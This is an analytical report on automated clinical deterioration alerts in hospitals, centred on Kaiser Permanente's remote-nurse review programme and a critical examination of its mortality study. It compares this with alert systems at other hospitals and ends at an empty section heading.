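Here λ is the number of alerts per hour, μ is the number one nurse can review per hour, and ρ is λ ÷ μ, the share of the time she is busy. At 42 alerts a day, λ is 1.75. If μ is 4, she is busy 44% of the time and an alert waits about 12 minutes on average before she opens the chart. If the alert rate doubles, she is busy 88% of the time and the average wait rises to an hour and 45 minutes, more than half of Kaiser's three-hour limit.

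The rate might double for a few hours when the morning's blood results come in, though a short peak would end before the queue grew quite that long. With the lower threshold in the table, the rate would double permanently. A second nurse would cut the average wait to about four minutes. The two nurses would then be idle more than half the time, but a team needs spare capacity to answer quickly.

This is why the size of the service matters so much. A single hospital with two alerts a day would pay for 24 hours of nursing to get half an hour of reviewing, or 12 paid hours per alert. If 21 such hospitals shared the service, keeping one nurse on duty would take 34 paid minutes per alert, and keeping two would take 69. A small hospital could give its reviewer other work between alerts, but the reviewer would then be busy and interrupted, which the arrangement is meant to avoid. With a large shared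 team, however, a single computer failure could stop review at every hospital at once.

Even with 21 hospitals, filtering may take more nursing hours than it saves. In the example, it spares the hospitals 19 calls a day. If each response takes an hour, as Pankhurst and colleagues assumed, that saves 19 hours of bedside nursing but requires at least 24 hours of remote nursing. The justification for the remote team has to be better care or the value of not interrupting people.

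### Rare targets and trust in automation

The reviewer spares the hospital false alerts by reading them herself, but people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the volunteers missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

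Psychologists have more than one explanation for why searchers miss rare targets. In signal detection theory, a searcher's errors depend on how well she can tell targets from other things and on her criterion, meaning how much evidence she wants before she reports a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that rarity mainly affects the criterion. Searchers can still recognise a target, but they become more likely to report that there isn't one, and they may also stop searching sooner.

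Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute missed rare targets to mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 60 volunteers each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the volunteer had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups. The two explanations may apply to different conditions. These volunteers never learned whether their answers were right, and several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review found a shift in criterion only when searchers did.

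That finding is a problem for a remote nurse who follows up on her calls. In the example, she would learn five times out of six that the patient had not deteriorated, and such feedback makes people more willing to dismiss the next case. The problem would be worse if she never heard about the true alerts she had withheld. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated misses reversed the usual bias, so a hospital could try telling its reviewers about every withheld alert that proved true.

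Adding a colleague is a less promising remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that also increased false alarms.

A tenth of the alerts the remote nurse reviews are true, the same proportion as in the harder half of the letter experiment. After she filters them, a sixth of the alerts that reach the RRT nurse are true. The filter makes the RRT nurse's task easier but leaves the remote nurse with the original one, so some of the fatigue may move to her. Still, looking for a letter among other letters is a poor model of reading a chart. Three nurses who split 42 alerts a day into eight-hour shifts each see about 14, and each alert concerns a real person. Boredom between alerts might be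 a bigger problem than their number.

Too much trust in the software would cause different errors. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little and making errors as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. A reviewer who knows that nine in ten alerts are false seems unlikely to trust them blindly, although on a busy night she might forward an alert just because the score was high.

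The absence of an alert is more likely to mislead people. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that clinicians tend to stop looking once a machine has given an answer, reportedly most of all when the answer is "normal". In the example, half of the patients who deteriorate never trigger an alert. Ward staff who know a remote team is watching might be reassured when they hear nothing from it, and they also hear nothing when a filtering reviewer withholds an alert. Nobody appears to have tested either effect on remote nurses who review deterioration alerts.

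### What helps when every alert gets through

A relaying reviewer avoids the losses from filtering, and she can still do a lot of good if hospitals are slow to respond. The number of deteriorating patients who get a proper response is roughly:

True alerts × share passed on × share answered properly

Suppose that hospitals respond properly to 70% of true alerts when the software sends them directly. With 4 true alerts a day, that is 2.8 patients a day. If every alert still went through, and a clear summary and a later check on the response raised the share to 90%, 3.6 patients a day would get a proper response. If a reviewer filtered the alerts and passed on 95% of the true ones, staff would have to respond properly to about 74% of those to match the original 2.8. That might be easy if staff take her calls more seriously, but the hospitals would need to measure it.

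Relaying an alert carries some risk, because a summary that plays down the problem could lead the RRT nurse to finish something else first. The hospital's records would still show that she got the alert. Checking afterwards whether anyone went to the patient carries less of this risk. It also takes little clinical judgement, so the tracking software that Kaiser's pilot team proposed might do it just as well.

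## The Kaiser mortality study

The main evidence that Kaiser's programme helps patients comes from one study, which Escobar and five co-authors published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2020. It covers the 19 hospitals that adopted the Advance Alert Monitor (AAM) after the two-hospital pilot. Among ward patients whose risk scores reached the alert threshold, the researchers compared deaths when the programme was running at the patient's hospital with deaths when it was not. After adjustment for other differences, 30-day mortality was 16% lower with the programme.

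### Staggered starts and retrospective alerts

Kaiser did not have enough implementation teams to start the programme at every hospital at once. It started at one hospital on 1 August 2016, a second in January 2017, a third in May 2017, and the last of the 19 on 14 January 2019. Eleven hospitals started in or after June 2018. The study runs from a year before the first launch until 28 February 2019, so every hospital contributed patients from before and after its start date.

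The rollout resembled a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the treatment and the order is random, but Kaiser randomized the order of only three of the 19 hospitals. Its leaders agreed that these three, which had the highest expected numbers of bad outcomes, would go first. Geography and the availability of the teams determined the order of the other 16.

The study began with 633,430 hospitalizations. The researchers dropped obstetric stays and those they could not assign to a hospital, and set aside 66,781 that started in intensive care. That left 548,838 ward hospitalizations, involving 326,816 patients. The score reached the threshold in 43,949 of these hospitalizations, or 8%. The programme was running during 15,487 of those and not during the other 28,462.

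Hospitals without the programme had no AAM scores for identifying comparison patients. The live scores from hospitals with the programme were also hard to use, because Kaiser had moved the calculation between servers and the apparent threshold had changed. The researchers therefore used stored medical records to calculate scores for every patient at every hospital, on admission, every hour afterwards and at each change of unit.

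If the 70-year-old man with pneumonia had been in a hospital still waiting for the programme, nobody would have received an alert at two in the morning. But the researchers would later have seen in his record that his risk passed 8% at that hour, and they would have counted his 30 days from then. For a similar patient at a hospital already running the programme, the count would start at the same point, whatever the remote nurse did next.

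The analysis is a regression in which, for each patient:

ln(risk of death) = hospital + trend + b × programme + patient characteristics

The hospital term gives each hospital its own usual level of mortality. The trend is a smooth curve, the same for all 19 hospitals, that allows for changes in mortality over the three and a half years. "Programme" is 1 if the hospital was live and 0 if not, and e raised to the power b is the adjusted relative risk. The estimate therefore reflects how much further mortality fell after hospitals went live than the regional trend would predict.

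The patient characteristics include age, sex, diagnosis, chronic illness, physiological instability on admission, any limits on resuscitation and whether the patient arrived in winter. They also include the first score to cross the threshold and how many hours into the stay it crossed.

### Results for patients who reached the threshold

| Outcome | With programme | Without programme | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
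|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Admission to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |
| Alive, out of hospital and not readmitted at 30 days | 66.3% | 62.5% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) |

The last ratio compares rates of discharge, so a figure above 1 means patients went home sooner. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), the press release for the study, gives average stays of 6.7 and 7.5 days instead. Those figures are consistent with an average that includes patients who died.

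Mortality was 23% lower with the programme in the raw data and 16% lower after adjustment. The difference probably shrank because mortality after an alert was already falling across the region, and the trend term removed that part of the improvement. Differences in severity can't explain much of the change, since the two groups were almost equally unstable on admission, and the patients with the programme were slightly older and had slightly more chronic illness.

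Deaths in hospital fell from 14.4% to 9.8%, a difference of 4.6 percentage points, and the unadjusted difference in deaths at 30 days was the same. The match is reassuring because a programme that brings in palliative care might send more dying patients home or to a hospice, which would reduce hospital deaths without saving anyone.

Escobar had planned to measure mortality at 90 days but switched to 30 because people inside Kaiser wanted an answer sooner. Over the shorter period, deaths that the programme only postponed could be counted as prevented. An analysis added later, which followed patients for a median of 0.8 years, found a similar reduction in the death rate (a ratio of 0.83). This makes it less likely that the programme only postponed deaths by a few weeks, although deaths soon after the alert strongly influence the result of such an analysis.

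### Where the figure of 520 deaths a year comes from

Escobar reports an adjusted mortality difference of 3.8 percentage points and converts this to 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients, "or to 520 deaths" a year among about 153,000 hospitalizations. The first conversion is easy to reproduce, since about 8% of ward patients reached the threshold and 3.8% of 8% is 0.3%, or three per 1,000.

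The second conversion does not match the total of 153,000 hospitalizations. Three deaths per 1,000 would be about 460, and rounding could raise that only to about 467. The confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.8 deaths per 1,000 has the same problem, because the researchers convert it to 209 to 831 deaths a year. Dividing each annual figure by its rate gives roughly 173,000 hospitalizations, which suggests that they used a different total.

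The likely source is the 615,619 hospitalizations that remained before the researchers excluded those that began in intensive care. They average about 172,000 a year over the study's 43 months. If this is right, the figure of 520 includes lives supposedly saved among patients who were not eligible for the programme. This is an inference, because the study gives no explanation, but it fits all three numbers. Using the study's own figure of 153,000, the estimate would be about 460 deaths prevented a year, with an interval of roughly 180 to 730.

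Even 460 may be too high. Applying a relative risk of 0.84 to the comparison group's 20.4% mortality gives a reduction of 3.3 percentage points, not 3.8, or about 400 fewer deaths a year. The 3.8 points presumably came from a separate calculation.

All of these annual figures are also projections for a year in which all 19 hospitals run the programme, whereas for most of the study most of them did not. Applying the 3.8 points to the 15,487 hospitalizations with the programme gives about 590 deaths avoided in the entire study. On a website for its staff, Kaiser Permanente calls the system "responsible for saving 520 lives per year" over the three and a half years, which would total about 1,800. This wording also presents an association as a cause. The National Quality Forum (2022), announcing a patient safety award for the programme, gave a range of 550 to 3,020 lives saved over four years,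 which better reflects the uncertainty of the estimate.

Three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients would still be a sizeable reduction, about one in 18, since about 54 of every 1,000 ward patients died within 30 days of admission. The programme has limited room to do better with its present alert threshold, because in more than 70% of those deaths the patient never triggered an alert during the hospitalization.

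### Whether the programme caused the improvement

At all 19 hospitals, raw mortality following an alert was lower after the launch than before it, by between one and 14 percentage points. The launches took place over two and a half years, so one well-timed event, such as a mild flu season, could not have produced the whole pattern. A steady regional improvement could have, but the analysis adjusts for that. The researchers' sensitivity analyses also all favoured the programme, including one that added the two pilot hospitals and extended the data back to November 2012, a year before the pilot began.

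The risk ratios for individual hospitals are weaker evidence that the programme's benefit was consistent. They range from 0.9 to 1.5, which Escobar describes as "limited variation", and Patient Safety Solutions' *An Early Warning System and Response System That Work* (2020), an enthusiastic commentary, lists similar results across hospitals among the study's merits. The ratios compare each hospital's mortality with mortality at the first hospital to adopt the programme. The model estimated one programme effect for all 19 hospitals, so the ratios can't show whether some benefited more than others.

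If better hospitals had gone first, the hospital terms would have adjusted for it. Kaiser also did not start with hospitals that were having an unusually bad year and were due to recover, since mortality at the first three before launch was 20%, 24% and 21%, close to the overall average. The harder problem is that a hospital may have been ready to start because it was already improving, perhaps under a new nursing director. AHRQ PSNet notes that Kaiser's deployment strategy included an assessment of each hospital's readiness. If a hospital improved for its own reasons at about the time it went live, this analysis could not distinguish that improvement from an effect of the programme. Drawing lots for the order would have left such timing to chance.

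The confidence interval is probably too narrow for a related reason. The researchers calculated it by drawing 1,000 random samples of patients within each hospital. This accounts for chance differences between patients, but not for fluctuations that affect a whole hospital, and the study included only 19 hospitals.

#### Odd features of the data

Raw mortality after an alert fell most at the hospitals that had run the programme for the shortest time. It fell by about six percentage points at the first four hospitals. At the six that started in or after mid-November 2018, it fell by about eight, to 11%, although they had the programme only in winter and for at most three and a half months. The later hospitals may have learned from the earlier ones, or mortality may have been falling everywhere by then.

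The study counted patients with unknown 30-day outcomes as survivors, which may also have contributed. The longest follow-up it reports is 3.6 years, the length of the study, so the researchers probably stopped tracking deaths when the study ended. If so, a patient who had an alert in late February 2019 and died in March would count as alive. Every hospital was using the programme by then, so all such errors would favour it. The effect on the main result is probably small. That month supplied only about 7% of the hospitalizations with the programme, and missing a third of its deaths would lower the group's mortality by less than half a percentage point.

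The number of patients with alerts is odd too. At all 19 hospitals, the number of hospitalizations reaching the threshold each day rose after the launch, typically by about a fifth. At the first hospital it rose from 2.9 to 3.9. Wards may have become busier, or their patients sicker. But patients at live hospitals could also enter the alerted group in an extra way, because the researchers began follow-up at the first retrospective or actual alert, and only live hospitals had actual alerts.

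If the actual alerts included borderline patients whom the retrospective calculation would have missed, mortality after an alert would fall even if no patient benefited. Mortality among the remaining patients could also fall, because some of the sickest would have moved into the alert group. The admission data suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. The average instability score on admission was 97.8 with the programme and 98.3 without it, compared with 55.3 among patients who never triggered an alert. A large influx of milder cases should have lowered the average with the programme further.

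#### Patients without alerts

The researchers also analysed the 504,889 hospitalizations in which the score never reached the threshold, to check whether responding to alerts harmed other patients by leaving nurses less time for them. Patients without alerts left hospital very slightly later when the programme was running, but their mortality was no higher (adjusted ratio 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02).

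Patients without alerts also provide a check on the causal claim. If Kaiser's hospitals were getting better in general, these patients should have benefited too. Their mortality fell by only 3%, which suggests that the programme specifically helped patients with alerts. Even if that 3% was all due to general improvement, and patients with alerts benefited equally from it, adjusting for it would only lower their mortality reduction from 16% to about 13%. The check isn't conclusive, however, because very sick patients may gain more than others from better general care.

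Admissions to intensive care fell by 9% among patients with alerts, but they also fell by 6% among patients without alerts (ratio 0.94, interval 0.89 to 0.99). The remote nurses are unlikely to have caused the reduction among patients without alerts, because they did not open those patients' charts. The rapid response team (RRT) nurses might have, because they made rounds of high-risk patients between alerts. Doctors might also have become more reluctant to use intensive care, or some of the patients most likely to need it might have been counted in the alerted group instead. Most of the reduction among patients with alerts could therefore have happened without any alerts.

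#### The missing mechanism

If the programme saved lives, staff must have done something differently. Escobar found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments patients received or whether their care directives changed. The exception was that patients covered by the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral.

More palliative care could explain why fewer patients went to intensive care, but it does not obviously explain why fewer died. Early transfer to intensive care is no better an explanation, because total intensive care admissions fell. Earlier treatment on the ward is the most plausible mechanism, but the data were poorly suited to detecting it. A patient who gets the right antibiotic at 3 a.m. may look the same in a comparison of treatments as one who gets it at 9 a.m.

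The authors concede that they cannot rule out "broad institutional cultural change" as the cause. They also acknowledge that their design is less rigorous than an earlier, much smaller randomized trial of deterioration alerts, which found no reduction in hospital deaths. Their patients all belonged to a highly integrated health system where hospitalization rates were falling. The threshold for admission was therefore probably rising, and the patients may differ from those elsewhere.

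The program still seems more likely than not to have reduced deaths. Nineteen hospitals improved after launches on 17 different dates, mortality did not fall comparably among patients without alerts, and the oddities in the data look too small to explain the whole result. The size of the reduction is much less certain than an interval of 10% to 22% implies.

### What the study can say about the remote nurses

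The analysis treats the programme as either on or off. When it was turned on, a hospital got the risk score, remote nurse review, RRT nurses with no regular patients, a standard response to each alert, better access to palliative care and staff training, though some hospitals may already have had parts of this. No hospital in the main analysis got the score and the response without the remote nurses, so the 0.84 figure applies to the whole package and doesn't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from the remote nurses.

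The federal summary of the study, on AHRQ PSNet, wrongly describes the two pilot hospitals as the intervention group. Escobar left them out of the main analysis because they had followed a different protocol, and the other 19 hospitals all contributed patients to both groups. The pilot began without remote nurses, so if the summary were correct, the 16% reduction would be evidence for sending alerts straight to hospital staff. The summary also reports a shorter stay in intensive care, whereas the study measured admissions to it, and wrongly adds "per year" to the figure of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients.

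The two pilot hospitals first used the score without remote nurses and later adopted the same programme as the others. Kaiser could have tested remote review by comparing their mortality before and after the change, but the test would have been weak, because there were only two hospitals and they moved from six-hourly to hourly scoring at the same time. The sensitivity analysis that includes these hospitals does not separate the two periods, and Kaiser does not appear to have published one that does.

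The Escobar paper says that remote monitoring by nurses "appears to have been successful" but is not the only way to make sure that staff respond without tiring them with alerts. It calls for research into how much the predictive model, the clinical response and palliative care each contribute. Kaiser's press release credits workflow and collaboration as well as the electronic tools.

A randomized comparison would settle the question. The software could send half of the alerts directly to the RRT nurse and half to a remote nurse first, with everything else the same. When Kaiser introduced the programme, it had neither the technical means nor the organisational approval to randomize individual patients. In an October 2021 editorial, *Predictive Models for In-Hospital Deterioration in Ward Patients*, Escobar, Myers and Liu write that randomizing patients is becoming more feasible, though they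 expect that linking particular actions to outcomes will remain difficult in such a varied group of patients. They suggest that hospitals may need other ways to measure the effect of a package of actions, and should keep measuring it after the launch.

The same editorial mentions "substantial difficulty" with reducing alarm fatigue and with alerts for patients near the end of life, which might lead to unwanted transfers to intensive care. This is a stronger statement about fatigue than anything in the pilot papers, and it gives some support to Kaiser's stated reason for adding the remote nurses. The nurses could plausibly also reduce the problem with dying patients, since a person reading the chart is well placed to do so, but this does not show how many lives they saved.

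### The score outside Kaiser

Outside researchers have tested the AAM score but not the programme that uses it. Bakkes, de Bie Dekker and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Advanced Alert Monitor (AAM) in a Dutch Hospital*, applied the score to past records from the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven. In their abstract for the *43rd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2024), they report that 1,930 of 88,561 hospital episodes between December 2018 and January 2023 ended in death, intensive care or emergency surgery. The score's C statistic was 0.785, better than the 0.726 for NEWS, a simple points-based score, but below the 0.82 in Kaiser's own data.

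The loss of sensitivity was more serious. Kaiser's version of the score identified only 31.8% of the Dutch patients who deteriorated, so a remote nurse in Eindhoven would not have reviewed the other two thirds. When the researchers refitted the model to local data, sensitivity rose to 49.9%, close to Kaiser's figure, and the C statistic rose to 0.805. Some of the original shortfall may come from the different definition of deterioration, since Kaiser's does not include emergency surgery. Bakkes and colleagues also point to differences in patients, procedures and hospital culture. They conclude that a hospital adopting the score would probably need to refit it first, which requires several years of its own electronic records and someone who can do the statistics.

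*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) used the Kaiser model to show how much such accuracy figures depend on the method of counting. When only first alerts were counted, lowering the threshold from a 4% risk to a 2% risk raised the number of alerts from 61,753 to 131,296 and the number of true alerts from 8,351 to 11,728. About twice as many alerts therefore found 40% more patients who deteriorated. Both thresholds are well below Kaiser's 8%. The paper also cautions that past records cannot show what a randomized trial of the alerts would have found.

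In *Artificial Intelligence and Clinical Deterioration*, a review of five leading systems, Malycha, Bacchi and Redfern call Kaiser's work the "current gold standard" for developing and introducing a deterioration model. Two of the three belong to the team behind a competing system, which gives the praise some weight. But the praise is for Kaiser's methods, and the evidence is still a single result from 19 hospitals in one health system. By 2023 several other organisations had asked Kaiser about adopting the programme or a similar one, according to AHRQ PSNet, but none appears to have published its effect on mortality.

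## Studies of alerts sent without a remote reviewer

Every hospital in Kaiser's main analysis got the risk score, the hospital response and the remote nurses together. Hospitals elsewhere have used other scores without remote nurses, sending alerts to ward nurses, to doctors or straight to the rapid response team (RRT). If alerts save lives only when a remote nurse reads the chart first, these hospitals should have seen little benefit. Their results can therefore show whether a programme needs such nurses to work at all, though not how much Kaiser's nurses add.

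### Early trials in St. Louis and North Carolina

The first trials were discouraging. In a randomized crossover trial published in 2013, Bailey and colleagues tested automated alerts on eight general medical wards at a teaching hospital in St. Louis. Each ward had periods when the software paged the nurse in charge if a patient's score crossed the threshold, and control periods when it paged nobody. The alerts identified patients at higher risk, since about 10% of patients with an alert died in hospital, compared with about 1% of the others. But paging the nurse did not change how likely patients who crossed the threshold were to die or go to intensive care.

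The same hospital then tried sending the alerts to its RRT, in a trial that Kollef and colleagues published in 2014. They randomized 571 patients whose scores had crossed the threshold, and the RRT nurse received alerts for half of them. Those patients went home after 8.4 days, compared with 9.4 for the control group, but death rates were similar at 7.3% and 7.7%, or 21 or 22 deaths in each group. A reduction as large as Kaiser's would have meant three or four fewer deaths, too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance.

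The two St. Louis trials come fairly close to a direct comparison of alert recipients, because they tested the same type of alert at the same hospital but sent it to different recipients. The results slightly favour the RRT, but the trials took place at different times and a shorter stay is a modest gain. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems, supported by information technology*, a review of hospital command centres, describes a longer study of general medicine units that combined a rapid response system with automated alerts. RRT activations rose from year to year, while cardiac arrests fell by 3.4 a year and the median stay by about two hours a year. Over several years, these changes could have had many causes.

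Alerts to bedside nurses did worst at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Bedoya and colleagues reported in 2019 on two hospitals that had built the NEWS score into their electronic records, with a pop-up warning for high scores. They compared about 85,000 patients from the year before and the year after the warnings began, and found no clear change in the rate of intensive care transfer or death. The nurses had generally ignored the warnings, probably because most were false alarms. At the academic hospital, only 2.2% of warnings came within 12 hours before a transfer or death, so a nurse would have had to answer about 45 of them to find one such patient. In Kaiser's pilot, the figure was 10 to 12.

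DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a later system that relies on software rather than on people hired to read the warnings. It recalculates a patient's risk every 20 minutes, sends a page when the risk crosses a threshold, and then silences further notifications about that patient for six hours.

### Alerts to ward nurses and doctors

More recent programmes that alert ward staff also set out what they should do next. At Stanford University's hospital, an alert from the Epic Deterioration Index went to the patient's nurse and physician, who worked through a checklist in a short "huddle". *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) evaluated this programme on four general medicine units.

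The researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a cut-off with patients just below it. The alert threshold was a score of 65. A patient whose score peaks at 66 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 64, but only the first patient's nurse and doctor get an alert, so the alert is the likely cause of any sudden difference in outcomes at 65. Of 9,938 patients admitted to the units, 963 had scores close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. The researchers found no sudden jump at the threshold in the patient characteristics they measured, which supports the assumption that the two groups were alike.

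Among patients whose scores were at the alert threshold, the programme was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in escalations of care (an RRT call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest), or about ten fewer patients in every hundred. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very large or almost nothing. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest, whose scores were far above it. The main outcome did not include deaths, so the result is not evidence about mortality.

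The choice of outcome also complicates the Stanford result. A nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient have less reason to call the RRT, so some of the "prevented" escalations may be calls that the huddle replaced. Replacing those calls could still be useful, but it isn't the same as preventing deterioration. Researchers in New Jersey, whose study appears below, treat a rise in RRT calls as a sign that their programme was working.

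CHARTwatch, used at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has been studied for its effect on deaths. The software runs every hour. According to *From compute to care*, an account by the people who deployed it, high-risk alerts go to the charge nurse's phone and to the general medicine doctors' phones, which residents usually carry. Charge nurses also get an email twice a day listing all the ward's patients. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) adds that a senior clinician assesses the patient right away and that nurses then check on the patient every one to two hours. At another hospital in the group, the team leader on the ward relays each alert she gets to the patient's nurse and doctor, much as Kaiser's remote nurses seem to do.

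Verma and colleagues compared 4,023 general medicine admissions while CHARTwatch was in use to 9,626 from before it was introduced. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. After the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the reduction was 26%, the figure in the hospital's headline.

The study also included 8,470 admissions to specialist units without CHARTwatch in the same hospital. This allows a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in deaths on the general medicine ward with the change on the specialist units over the same period. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) report the result in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related studies, as a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.24. The estimate is close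 to the headline figure, so the trend on the specialist units does not account for the improvement. But the interval includes both a 50% decrease in the risk of death and a 24% increase.

There are two other reasons for caution about the Toronto data. First, the share of patients who became high-risk was 17% before CHARTwatch and 12% with it. Closer attention might have kept some patients from becoming high-risk, but the ward may instead have had healthier patients in the later period, a difference the weighting may not have fully removed. Second, the researchers counted only non-palliative deaths, so an alert that prompted a doctor to arrange palliative care could take a death out of the count without preventing it.

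Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The software used the same score to generate alerts for two groups of patients but sent them for only one group, either to the patients' nurses and physicians or to a rapid response team of intensive care physicians. The trade site HIT Consultant reports that patients whose alerts were sent were more likely to receive escalated care and less likely to die. This design helps separate the effect of an alert from the kind of patient who triggers one, but the researchers did not randomize. They also combined the two routes in one group, so the overall result cannot show which route worked.

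#### When the bedside nurse does the filtering

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied software in two emergency departments that warned a patient's nurse of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse decided whether to tell the physician, and nurses passed on about 55% of the warnings. The researchers sent the warnings to nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and never see the warning.

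Mortality among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. The study measured outcomes when nurses filtered the warnings, although these nurses were at the bedside and could look at the patient before deciding. They withheld nearly half of the warnings while outcomes improved overall, but the study doesn't show that withholding them helped. Patients whose warnings reached a physician were more likely to get antibiotics on time, though the nurses presumably passed on the clearest cases.

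### A score that the whole team can see

The largest randomized trial in this group tested the CONCERN early warning system, which puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name on the list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. Anyone on the patient's team can click the icon for details, but the system does not alert a particular person or require anyone to acknowledge the icon. The trial did not change the hospitals' policies for escalating care.

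CONCERN's inputs are also unusual. The model looks for patterns in how nurses chart, on the theory that a worried nurse checks more often. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not one of the trial's authors, lists some of the signs in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. A nurse may take vital signs more often than usual, take them in the middle of the night when staff normally let patients sleep, or give more of the medicines prescribed "as needed". The model also uses the nurses' written notes. Kaiser's remote nurse adds human judgement after the software has calculated a score, whereas CONCERN's score already reflects the bedside nurse's judgement, so a remote reviewer would probably have less to add from the notes.

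Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomized 74 hospital units and showed the icons to teams on half of them. The trial ran for a year at each of two American health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower on units with the icons (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). Patients on those units also developed slightly less sepsis and went home sooner, but they were 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

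The study found a 36% reduction, more than twice Kaiser's, using a coloured icon and no new staff. Random assignment is a good reason to take this result seriously, but some details of the analysis make the size of the effect doubtful.

There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays (0.55%) on units with the icons and 265 among 27,869 (0.95%) on the others. NEJM Journal Watch calculates from these rates that the system would need to cover 250 patients to prevent one death. The raw rates exaggerate the difference because, by chance, the control group had 12 intensive care units and the icon group had only nine. Applying the adjusted ratio, which accounts for intensive care, to the control group's 0.95% gives about 300 patients per death prevented.

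A larger concern is that the survival analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. If that event was an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a later death did not count. Unplanned transfers were more common on units with the icons, so the analysis stopped following more very sick patients in that group. Intensive care may have saved many of them, which would be a real benefit, but the analysis cannot distinguish them from patients who died there instead of on the ward.

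The trial also excluded patients who received an order against resuscitation, or for comfort care only, before any of the outcome events. Doctors write many of these orders during the stay, sometimes because they realise the patient is getting worse. If a red icon prompted such an order, the patient would be left out of the analysis, whereas a similar patient on a control unit might stay in it and count as a death. It is unclear how often this happened. Both problems would favour the icons, so the true effect is probably smaller than 36%, though only a great many such cases would erase it.

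Gleason worries that the same patient might get a different score at a hospital with different charting habits. These habits vary between hospitals, units and nurses on the same unit, and a nurse on a hectic shift may enter readings hours late.

### Alerts sent straight to the rapid response team

If the pneumonia patient in the earlier example had been in a hospital that alerts its RRT directly, the RRT nurse would have received a phone alert when his score crossed the threshold at two in the morning, before anyone had read his chart.

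*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* tested such alerts by comparing periods before and after the notifications began. Among patients whose readings met the criteria for notification, deaths fell from 67 of 304 (22.0%) to 63 of 365 (17.3%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Staff gave antibiotics after 61% of notifications, up from 47%, and drugs to open the airways after 33%, up from 23%. Escobar found no such change in treatment at Kaiser. Among patients with an order against resuscitation, the share who already had it at their first notification rose from 35% to 52%, so the two groups may not have been equally ill or equally likely to want treatment.

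The main evidence for this route is much newer and larger. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced automatic alerts to the rapid response team (RRT). Nahass and colleagues reported the results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) lists two large academic hospitals, six community teaching hospitals and three without teaching programmes, so the findings do not depend on one elite centre.

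#### How the New Jersey programme works

The hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which Stanford also used and which did relatively poorly when Edelson and colleagues compared six scores at Yale. The index runs from 0 to 100. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, says it draws on 31 items in the record and that the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. Patients who score below 30 are coded green, those from 30 to 59 yellow, and those with higher scores red.

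A committee began checking the tool in February 2023 at the group's main hospital in New Brunswick. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the committee adjusted the tool because it was too sensitive. It chose to send alerts to the rapid response team (RRT) rather than the bedside nurse or attending physician, to limit the burden on ward staff and avoid delays. A pilot began in May 2023. Three more hospitals with differently composed RRTs joined later that year, and the rest followed in March 2024.

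When a patient's status turns red, the rapid response team gets a text message giving the main reason for the alert. The software withholds the message if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules handle part of the filtering that a reviewer would otherwise do, in the cases that are easiest to judge.

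#### What happened to the patients

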